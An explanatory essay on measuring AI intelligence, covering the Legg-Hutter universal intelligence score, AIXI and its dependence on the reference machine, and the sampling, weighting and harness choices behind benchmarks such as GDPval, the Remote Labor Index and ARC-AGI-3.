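A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter describe one with an intricate structure that always gives the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score. They still weight environments by complexity, because an agent using Occam's razor is choosing between explanations of its whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

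The score also ignores how much computation an agent needs. An agent that took a billion years over each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human problem-solving ability wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as important but separate from intelligence.

### Why nobody can compute the score

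No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. We could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The second program would need only a few more instructions than the first, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. But it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a longer original program if we raise the threshold.

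A tester could try to find the shortest program for an environment by running all the short ones. Some of them never stop, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which. When a program produces the right output, its length is an upper limit on the environment's complexity. The limit may fall as shorter programs finish, but the tester can't know when it has reached its final value. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the score "only asymptotically computable".

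Even a tester who knew the weights would face infinitely many environments, each of which goes on forever. Listing the environments is a smaller obstacle, because although no program can list exactly the solvable problems, a program can list a slightly wider set that includes some environments that stop responding partway through.

One way to get computable weights is to count a program's running time as part of its complexity, so that a short program that takes very long to run no longer counts as simple. Legg and Hutter suggest this, as does *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011). But it would change the score by giving less weight to slow environments.

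### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The highest possible Legg-Hutter score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier. It works as follows:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, and gives simpler ones a higher probability.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.
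3. For each possible action, it calculates the average future reward over all the environments, weighted by their current probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest average.

Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average. AIXI isn't computable either, since it uses Kolmogorov complexity and considers infinitely many environments.

Its first place depends on the reference machine. By the *invariance theorem*, switching machines changes the complexity of an object by at most the length of a compiler, a fixed program that lets one universal machine simulate another. Theorists therefore often treat the choice of machine as unimportant, and for a string of a trillion bits, a few thousand bits hardly matter. But the Legg-Hutter score uses complexity as an exponent, so a change of only ten bits can multiply or divide an environment's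 weight by 1,024.

### Heaven, hell and the reference machine

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do. They discount later rewards so that a reward of 1 in every round has a total value of 1. They call an environment that always gives a reward of 1 "heaven" and one that always gives 0 "hell".

In their simplest example, an agent's first action decides everything. Action $\alpha$ leads to heaven and action $\beta$ leads to hell. They then choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total, while all the environments in the ordinary mixture share the other 0.1% in their usual proportions. If $v$ is an agent's score under the ordinary weights, its new score is

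$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times v \quad \text{if it starts with } \alpha,$$

$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times v \quad \text{if it starts with } \beta.$$

Since $v$ is between 0 and 1, every agent that always starts with $\alpha$ scores above 0.999, and every agent that always starts with $\beta$ scores below 0.001. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the first move. An agent that chose its first move by tossing a fair coin would score about 0.5.

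A universal machine with weights like these is easy to build. Under a closely related definition, an environment's weight is the chance that random bits form a program for it. We can add ten bits to the start of every program, as in the language that made the halting problem look easy, and have the machine run the heaven-or-hell environment unless all ten are 1. That environment then gets at least 1,023/1,024 of the weight, or just over 99.9%.

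Leike and Hutter use the same idea against AIXI. For an AIXI built on an ordinary machine, they consider an environment in which its first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Nobody can run AIXI to find out its first action, but there is an environment of this kind for each possible action, so one of them fits. If a new machine gives that environment 99.9% of the weight, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. An AIXI built on the new machine would again score highest, so AIXI is optimal only if the agent and the score use the same machine.

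They also show that any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, can score as close to the maximum as we like, even a policy of doing nothing. To show this, they construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They call the resulting weights the *dogmatic prior*.

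Suppose the dogmatic environment has $100/101$ of the weight and the ordinary mixture has $1/101$. An agent that disobeys gets nothing from the dogmatic environment, so it can expect at most $1/101$. An agent that obeys can expect whatever the policy would earn in the ordinary mixture, so the best agent obeys if that is more than $1/100$. Giving the ordinary mixture less weight lowers this threshold, so we can make the best agent obey for as many rounds as we like. Discounting makes any reward after those rounds negligible.

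The policy earns the same score as it would under the ordinary weights, but the new machine lowers the maximum score to match it. Each policy needs its own machine, so the result doesn't mean that all policies do well on the same one.

There is also a machine on which all agents tie if only the first $m$ rounds count. Suppose the only actions are left and right. Every program on this machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one per round, which determine whether left and right are swapped in that round. All combinations of swaps have equal weight, so whichever action the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive left or right. Every agent therefore has the same expected reward, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

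The choice of machine matters less for a program that only predicts a sequence. It sees the right answer after every guess, so a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial weights make a harmless action look disastrous, it may never try that action and discover the error.

### Can a natural machine fix the score?

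Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They proposed using only simple machines, for example by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. They expected the choice among these machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also found that the ranking of their simple example agents wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

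Legg and Veness say that AIXI would score well on any machine if it could first train on sample environments, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. In the heaven-or-hell example, a few samples would show AIXI which action to avoid. Legg and Veness still expect the machine to matter for more limited agents.

Leike and Hutter consider accepting a machine only if it and some reference machine can each emulate the other with a short compiler. This would exclude the machine on which all agents tie, if the test is long enough. That machine needs $m$ extra bits to run ordinary programs in a test of $m$ rounds, so for a million rounds the compiler would be a million bits long.

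Limiting compiler length wouldn't exclude the heaven-or-hell machine, which can run any ordinary program after ten extra bits, about one character of text. The compiler in the other direction has to describe only the ordinary machine and one very simple environment. Any limit strict enough to exclude this machine would also exclude nearly every pair of real programming languages. Leike and Hutter object more generally that compiler lengths have to be measured from some reference machine, so someone still has to choose one.

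They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid choosing a universal machine at all. He imagined universal machines simulating one another, with shorter compilers making a simulation more likely. He looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines were most natural, but no such distribution exists.

The constructions are artificial, and a tester acting in good faith wouldn't use them. But they show that the formula provides no way to distinguish a sensible machine from an absurd one, so the tester has to make that judgment, as with any other weighting.

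### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness tested how the score behaves on one machine that they considered natural. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, uses random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. They added a ninth that produces a random symbol. The test has four steps:

1. Generate a program one random symbol at a time until an end marker comes up.
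2. Use the program as an environment. In each round it reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation.
3. Let the agent play for a fixed number of rounds and record its average reward.
4. Repeat this with many programs and average the results.

The tester doesn't need to compute Kolmogorov complexity, because short programs come up more often and so get more weight. Legg and Veness avoid the halting problem by discarding any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also run each program with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages 0.

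They compared six agents. The simplest acted at random. Another, called Freq, ignored all observations and usually chose the action with the best average reward so far. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. The most sophisticated was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

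After 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected, with the random agent last, then Freq, then the Q-learning agents, and MC-AIXI first. All the learning agents did worse in shorter tests, and MC-AIXI lost first place because it learned slowly. The number of rounds can therefore affect which agent wins, but the original formula doesn't include it.

In another experiment, MC-AIXI's score consistently rose when it put more effort into planning. Letting it build larger models of the environment seemed to help only up to a certain size, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

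Legg and Veness also got qualitatively the same results when they made small changes to the machine. They used 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of 5, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and allowed more computing time in each round. But they tried only variants of BF, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen with a very different language. They found it encouraging that their first choice of machine worked.

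They judged the test largely by whether it ranked the agents as they expected. This is a reasonable check for gross errors but, as they acknowledge, it can't show that the test measures intelligence. It would also help less with two advanced agents whose order nobody knew in advance.

### Do simple environments decide the result?

Alexander (2019) says in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the Legg-Hutter score is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He claims, without proof, that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

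The first half of this is true on any machine, because there are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits and infinitely many environments. The second half depends on the machine. Each extra bit halves the weight of an environment, but it can also nearly double the number of environments, so their combined weight may fall slowly. If a machine requires 100 extra bits before every program, no environment has a complexity of 100 bits or fewer, and Alexander's claim is false. Every machine has some cutoff below which 99% of the weight lies, but it could be far above 100 bits.

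Alexander is roughly right about BF, a more realistic test case. If its nine instructions and the end marker are equally likely, each symbol takes about 3.3 bits, so 100 bits is about 30 symbols. Legg and Veness kept only programs that both read an input and write an output. Under these assumptions, about 11% of the programs they kept are longer than 30 symbols. The share of the weight on environments above 100 bits may be even lower, since a shorter program might produce the same environment.

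But not every program below his cutoff is simple. Almost 40% of the programs in Legg and Veness's sample had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant part of the weight was on programs of 20 or more. They found that environments with fewer than 5 symbols weren't very interesting, while many with 30 seemed "quite incomprehensible". An agent would need to do more than spot trivial patterns to get a high score.

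Alexander's alternative is to hold an election between two agents. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earned more reward in it, whatever the margin. Because there are infinitely many environments, he uses an *ultrafilter*, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to decide the election. With the kind he needs, no finite set of environments can affect the outcome, so two agents could perform very differently on every task that anyone will ever set and still tie. The winner can also depend on which ultrafilter he chooses, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of the kind he needs. His method removes the bias towards simple environments, but it is even further from a usable test.

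### Testing people and programs together

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had already built a test from similar theory in 1998. Their C-test asks for missing letters in sequences, as IQ tests do, but uses a computable version of complexity to rate how hard each question is. For example, "a, d, g, j, _" has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _" has a complexity of 12, and the answer is g, because the letters alternate between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g.

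People have taken the C-test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. Grading the questions takes a lot of computing, though. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. They also object that the test leaves out exploration, because the test-taker only looks at a finished sequence and never has to try actions to find out what they do.

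In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test for any subject, including humans, animals, machines and extraterrestrials. They called it an *anytime* test because the tester could stop at any moment and still have a score, though a longer test would give a more accurate one.

In 2011, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others gave people and a program interactive tests of this kind. Legg and Veness report that the environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved through these states along a fixed random path. The people did no better than the program, a basic Q-learning program that kept a table of its estimates.

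The program could do nothing outside such environments, so the result is a reason not to read these scores as measures of general ability. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already noted that much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses, so humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. The test gives no special weight to the human world, so people get no credit for being good at living in it.

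### How Google DeepMind uses the score

The score is still used as a theoretical reference point. Genewein and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, use it to describe a continuum of machine intelligence with AIXI at the upper end. They don't calculate a score for any AI system or say what score would count as AGI.

Their working definitions compare AI with people instead. AGI is roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. By their standard, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

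They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method. A trained model can fairly be compared only with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised system could beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only when the set of tasks is broad enough.

This complicates their suggestion of including only tasks of current and future human interest. They note that a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. A softer version would keep every computable task but make the ones that interest people more probable. One way to do this is to choose a different universal machine, so the score's dependence on that choice, which Leike and Hutter criticise, could also be used to build in human interests.

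Legg and Veness had considered a similar idea, a reference machine complex enough to resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often in the test as in life. They chose BF because such a machine would be far harder to develop. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it, though someone would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

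## Replacing the infinite set with a list of tasks

Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can do office work needs a list of office tasks short enough to finish, rather than an average over all computable tasks. A few hundred tasks then have to represent millions, much as a pollster's sample of a thousand voters represents a whole country.

### From a population to a percentage

Pollsters have names for the parts of this procedure. The *target population* is everything the tester wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the paid work that people do on computers. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the tester picks, such as a government database of occupations or the job categories on a freelancing website. Building a benchmark then takes five steps:

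1. Decide on the target population.
2. Find a sampling frame that covers as much of it as possible.
3. Select items from the frame, ideally at random.
4. Give each item a weight (usually the same for all).
5. Run the system on every item, grade the results and take the weighted average.

Take again the system that solved 400 of 500 items, and assume that a tester drew them at random from a much longer list. Another draw of 500 would probably give a slightly different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of the difference between such a score and the system's score on the whole list. For a share $p$ of $N$ items it is

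$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the system's true score on the longer list. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

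### Related items

The formula treats each item as an independent draw, but benchmarks often ask several questions about the same document, and a system that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. If the items come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$.

For 100 documents with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is $\sqrt{3}$. The standard error rises to 3.1 points, and the interval widens to about 6 points either way. If the five answers about a document are always all right or all wrong, the 500 items give only as much information as 100 would, and the interval is almost 8 points either way.

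Questions on different subjects can also be related by how they are written. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that the same few people usually write all of a benchmark's questions, each in a single wording. AI systems are sensitive to wording, so a system that handles those writers' style badly may lose points throughout the test.

One remedy is to ask each question in several ways, but the extra answers don't count as extra questions. Ten wordings of 500 questions produce 5,000 answers. Putting 5,000 into the formula would give a standard error of 0.6 points, which is much too small if the system tends to get all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. Jo and Wilson instead use a *clustered bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws questions at random, each with all its wordings, and measures how much the average varies between draws.

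### What the margin of error leaves out

All these intervals measure only the random error from sampling items within the sampling frame. Suppose the frame covers 40% of the target population and the system scores 80% on it. The system's share of the whole population is then 32% if it fails everything outside the frame and 92% if it solves everything outside. Testing 50,000 items from the same frame would shrink the margin of error to about a third of a percentage point, but the true share could still be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

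Most benchmark builders don't draw tasks at random from their frame. They ask experts to write tasks, or buy examples from people willing to sell them, and then discard whatever they can't grade. The standard error then describes only how much the score would vary if the same people kept producing tasks in the same way. That helps a tester judge whether one system beat another by luck, but not whether the result extends to other kinds of task.

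### BIG-bench and HELM

BIG-bench, a test suite from 2022, assembled a broad list by inviting researchers to contribute tasks they thought would challenge a language model. About 450 people sent in more than 200 tasks, on subjects from linguistics to chess. Larger models did better, but all of them did poorly compared with human raters.

BIG-bench's open invitation produced a variety of tasks, but its only sampling frame was what contributors happened to think of, so it's hard to say what population an average score describes. Other researchers later selected 23 tasks on which models hadn't yet beaten the average human rater and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. Low scores on that set were partly a result of this selection.

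To build HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, Stanford researchers first mapped out possible uses by task, subject area and language, then chose 16 core scenarios and listed what they had left out. They tested 30 models under the same conditions and measured qualities such as fairness and efficiency as well as accuracy. To rank the models, they counted how often each one beat another model on a scenario. A model's win rate therefore depended on which other models they tested, and adding a weak model could raise the win rates of the others.

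*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) cites both suites as efforts to reward competence across many domains. Newer benchmarks are meant to tie that breadth to something outside AI research, such as the labour market or the psychology of human intelligence.

### GDPval: tasks from listed occupations

To build OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if the model GPT-4o classified as digital at least 60% of the tasks listed for it in a US government database.

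This left 44 of the 831 occupations with available wage data. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a human expert.

The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation, so every occupation has a weight of $1/44$ regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. Despite the benchmark's name, GDP affects only which sectors are included.

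An expert in the same occupation grades each task by comparing the AI system's work with the human's, without being told which is which. The blinding was imperfect because work by xAI's model Grok occasionally included the model's name. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report a win rate of 39.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5, counting only outright wins. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error on the top score is up to about 6.6 points either way, or more if tasks from the same occupation resemble each other. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

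Other researchers have since widened the list. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers, but notes that the added tasks are not a GDP-weighted sample. Estimates of how long the original tasks take also differ. *Joules-to-GDP* estimates that an expert would need a median of 2.34 hours for a GDPval task, while OpenAI's figure for the 220 tasks is 5 hours.

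### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on the freelancing website Upwork and ruled out 21, including those that need physical labour, take too long to show results or are hard to judge in a web browser. They then advertised for freelancers in the other 43 and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each.

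The researchers collected 550 projects this way and discarded many after review. The final set has 240, including some from outside Upwork, and covers only 23 of the 64 categories. It includes game development, architecture, product design and video animation. Most of the set is real commercial work, but it's not a random sample of what clients buy, because it depends on which projects the freelancers chose to sell and which of those the researchers kept.

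Mazeika and colleagues compared the projects with the market on one property, length. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, which matches a random sample of Upwork jobs. This suggests that the projects are typical in length, but it doesn't show that they are typical in other ways.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI deliverable passes if at least two of them think that it fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The percentage of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. In the first results, the best system was an AI agent called Manus, which passed on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 passed on 4 (1.7%).

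The rate has since risen a lot. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

An increase from 6 projects to 38 is far too large to be sampling error. But these models also ran in better harnesses, so not all of the increase is due to the models. The harness had already made a difference in 2025, when GPT-5 passed four projects using a command line and only two when it had to operate a computer through the screen.

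Mazeika and colleagues also report the total value of the projects each model completed, which amounts to weighting each project by its price. In the first results, Grok 4 passed five projects and GPT-5 passed four, so Grok 4 had the higher automation rate. But freelancers had earned $858 for the five projects Grok 4 passed and $1,180 for the four GPT-5 passed. Weighting by price therefore reverses their order, although neither order means much with so few successes.

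### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one and 1.7% on the other

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both tested OpenAI's GPT-5 within a few months of its release in August 2025. Its GDPval results alone might have led someone to conclude that AI was close to matching professionals, but its Remote Labor Index results alone would have made AI look almost useless for paid work.

Most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing activities that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration, while the projects in their Remote Labor Index require a complete product. GDPval includes some video and design files, but the Remote Labor Index contains far more of this work, and AI systems handled it badly. The failures they describe include an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, floor plans that didn't match the client's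 sketches, and a house whose appearance changed between 3D views. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data visualisation.

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are also longer than GDPval's tasks, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5, according to each benchmark's own figures. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so GDPval scores would presumably have been lower if its tasks had been as long as the freelance projects.

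The pass rules also differ, which makes the two percentages hard to compare. GDPval measures how often a model's work is judged better than a human expert's, so a second, equally good expert would win only about half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, work passes if it matches the original freelancer's, so an equally good second freelancer should pass nearly every project. GPT-5's 39% on GDPval was therefore not far below what a human would get, while its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index was close to the bottom of the scale.

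Work that loses a comparison on GDPval may still be usable. When other experts reviewed a set of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if this set was typical, it would have scored roughly 80% under a rule that counted all usable work as a success.

Nobody has scored both sets of tasks under one pass rule, so we can't say exactly how much of the gap each difference explains. Both scores are accurate for their own lists. GPT-5 would have scored about 20% on an even mix of GDPval-style tasks and freelance projects, and other mixes would give scores between 1.7% and 39%.

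Neither benchmark covers whole jobs. Both exclude manual work and anything that requires talking to a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over an entire digital profession.

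GDPval itself provides some evidence for this. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests because it struggled to work out the missing context, something employees often have to do.

### Ten domains of human ability

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take their list from psychology instead of the labour market. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into specific abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in human test results.

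Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains and give each one 10% of the total. Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. They describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can then test a system by hand with the best materials available. Because there is no fixed set of items, developers will find it harder to train for the test, but two graders may reach different totals.

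| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 now has three very different percentages, all from 2025:

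| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 44 US occupations | Mostly paid freelance projects | Ten domains of human cognition |
| Size | 220 graded tasks | 240 projects | No fixed number |
| Weights | Equal for each task | Equal for each project | 10% for each domain |
| Grader | Expert comparing two pieces of work | Majority of three evaluators | Anyone, by hand |
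| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights for the AGI score to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that these are "one of many possible configurations".

A company that wants help with written analysis might give 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and divide the other 20% equally among the remaining six domains. GPT-5's total would then be

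$$0.2 \times (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7) + \tfrac{0.2}{6} \times (0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.79.$$

A company building a household assistant might instead give the 20% weights to vision and the three kinds of memory.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every domain | 27% | 57% | 30 points |
| Written analysis | 39% | 79% | 40 points |
| Household assistant | 19% | 39% | 20 points |

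GPT-5 could therefore be four fifths or only two fifths of the way to AGI, with no change in what it can do. It still stays ahead of GPT-4 in all three rows because it scores at least as high in every domain.

The score also depends on how the domains are divided. Long-term memory counts twice, once for storing information and once for retrieving it. Merging these into one domain and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

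Hendrycks and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own total. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, and say that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The total is an average, so a high score in one domain makes up for a zero in another. Multiplying the domain scores together would prevent this, but both models would then score 0. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

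The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI by level instead of by percentage. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, cover nine abilities, including language, vision, creativity and social interaction. Each ability has a scale of five levels, with a description of what a system at each level can do, and level 5 corresponds to full human ability. The OECD doesn't combine the nine ratings into a total, so it doesn't have to decide how much weight to give vision relative to language. However, the levels show only an order. A move from level 2 to level 3 may be a much bigger or smaller advance than a move from 3 to 4, and a system can improve a great deal without changing level.

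### The case for breadth

Dhar and colleagues argue that testers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over an environment of tasks, where a distribution $Q$ gives the probability of each task. This is the solved share weighted by $Q$, except that it allows partial credit.

Dhar and colleagues contrast generality with two other assumptions they find behind many intelligence tests: *stability*, the belief that some fixed set of tasks will always represent ability, and *realism*, the belief that good results come from a single underlying property called intelligence. They think we can do without both. Fixed sets go out of date as models master them or learn tricks that work only on the test, and researchers still disagree about what intelligence is. Dhar and colleagues also found that models that did well on ARC-AGI,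 a set of abstract puzzles, weren't necessarily the ones people preferred on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

To illustrate, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports, and it does well. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and can't find one that suits all three. The example is a little unfair because the first engineer knows exactly which sports the robot will have to play, and that robot would fail too if someone added chess.

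Dhar and colleagues' approach has the same limit. They ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing, but a sample has to represent some population, so a tester still has to choose $Q$. They also extend a mathematical result showing that testing on $n$ tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about a model's average performance by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. The standard error shrinks by the same factor, and both results apply only to tasks drawn from $Q$.

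Their strongest point is that an average alone is not enough, even over a good sample. Suppose one system solves every easy task and no hard ones, while another solves half of each. Both score 50% if easy and hard tasks are equally common, but we would use them very differently. Dhar and colleagues therefore want testers to plot success against difficulty, as a curve $\psi(h)$ where $h$ is the difficulty. They measure how spread out the successes are by

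$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\, \psi(h)\, dh,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the successes, and use $1/S$ as a second measure of generality. A system that is reliable up to some level of difficulty and then fails has a smaller spread than one whose successes are scattered.

However, $1/S$ does not measure how much a system can do. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets about 0.31, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets 0.11, even though it can do everything the first one can and more. Testers would have to report $1/S$ together with the difficulty the system can reach, such as the size of the largest maze in Burden's example.

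### Deciding what a score should mean

Jo and Wilson think the trouble starts before anyone chooses the items. A benchmark score is evidence about a system's capability, and they argue that testers can't interpret this evidence without first stating what they mean by capability. Most testers never do, but by reporting an average they adopt a theory anyway. Psychologists call it *classical test theory*, and it treats a result as a true score plus random error:

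$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon.$$

The errors average zero and don't depend on ability, so they tend to cancel out over a long test. This is plausible for a tired student who makes occasional slips, but less plausible for an AI system that reliably goes wrong on questions in a certain format, because asking more of those questions only repeats the error.

Other theories lead to different conclusions from the same answers. One treats capability as a set of separate skills, so that solving 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Another adds that one skill may depend on another. *Item response theory*, a statistical model that estimates ability and question difficulty together, gives more credit for success on harder questions.

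Jo and Wilson applied these theories to seven small open models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. Averaging and item response theory usually gave the same ranking of the models, which suggests that the choice between them often doesn't matter much for a simple ranking.

The choice of analysis method mattered more for other conclusions. One AI model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The AI models also did badly at recommending films. One skill model could explain this only by weak social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson used a skill model that also included world knowledge, it attributed much of the failure to weak world knowledge instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose sharply.

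They don't claim that any of these theories is correct, and the skill models depend heavily on the researcher's guess about which skills a question needs. They also accept that engineers may prefer a quick average to check whether a change has helped. They object to using such an average as scientific evidence of progress without stating the assumptions behind it.

Those assumptions affect how GDPval scores should be interpreted. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to check its files carefully. If capability means knowing how to do the work, the model was no more capable than before, and its original score was too low. But if capability means producing work an employer can use straight away, the original score was right and the instructions made the system better.

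## What counts as solving a task

A few extra instructions changed GPT-5's score on GDPval. Other changes to a test's rules can affect a score much more, even with the same model and tasks.

### What the harness lets the model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, used two different harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra on the same games in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

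The two harnesses differ in what the model retains as it plays. The Standard harness lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from earlier requests. When the record gets too long, *compaction* condenses it so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

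| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

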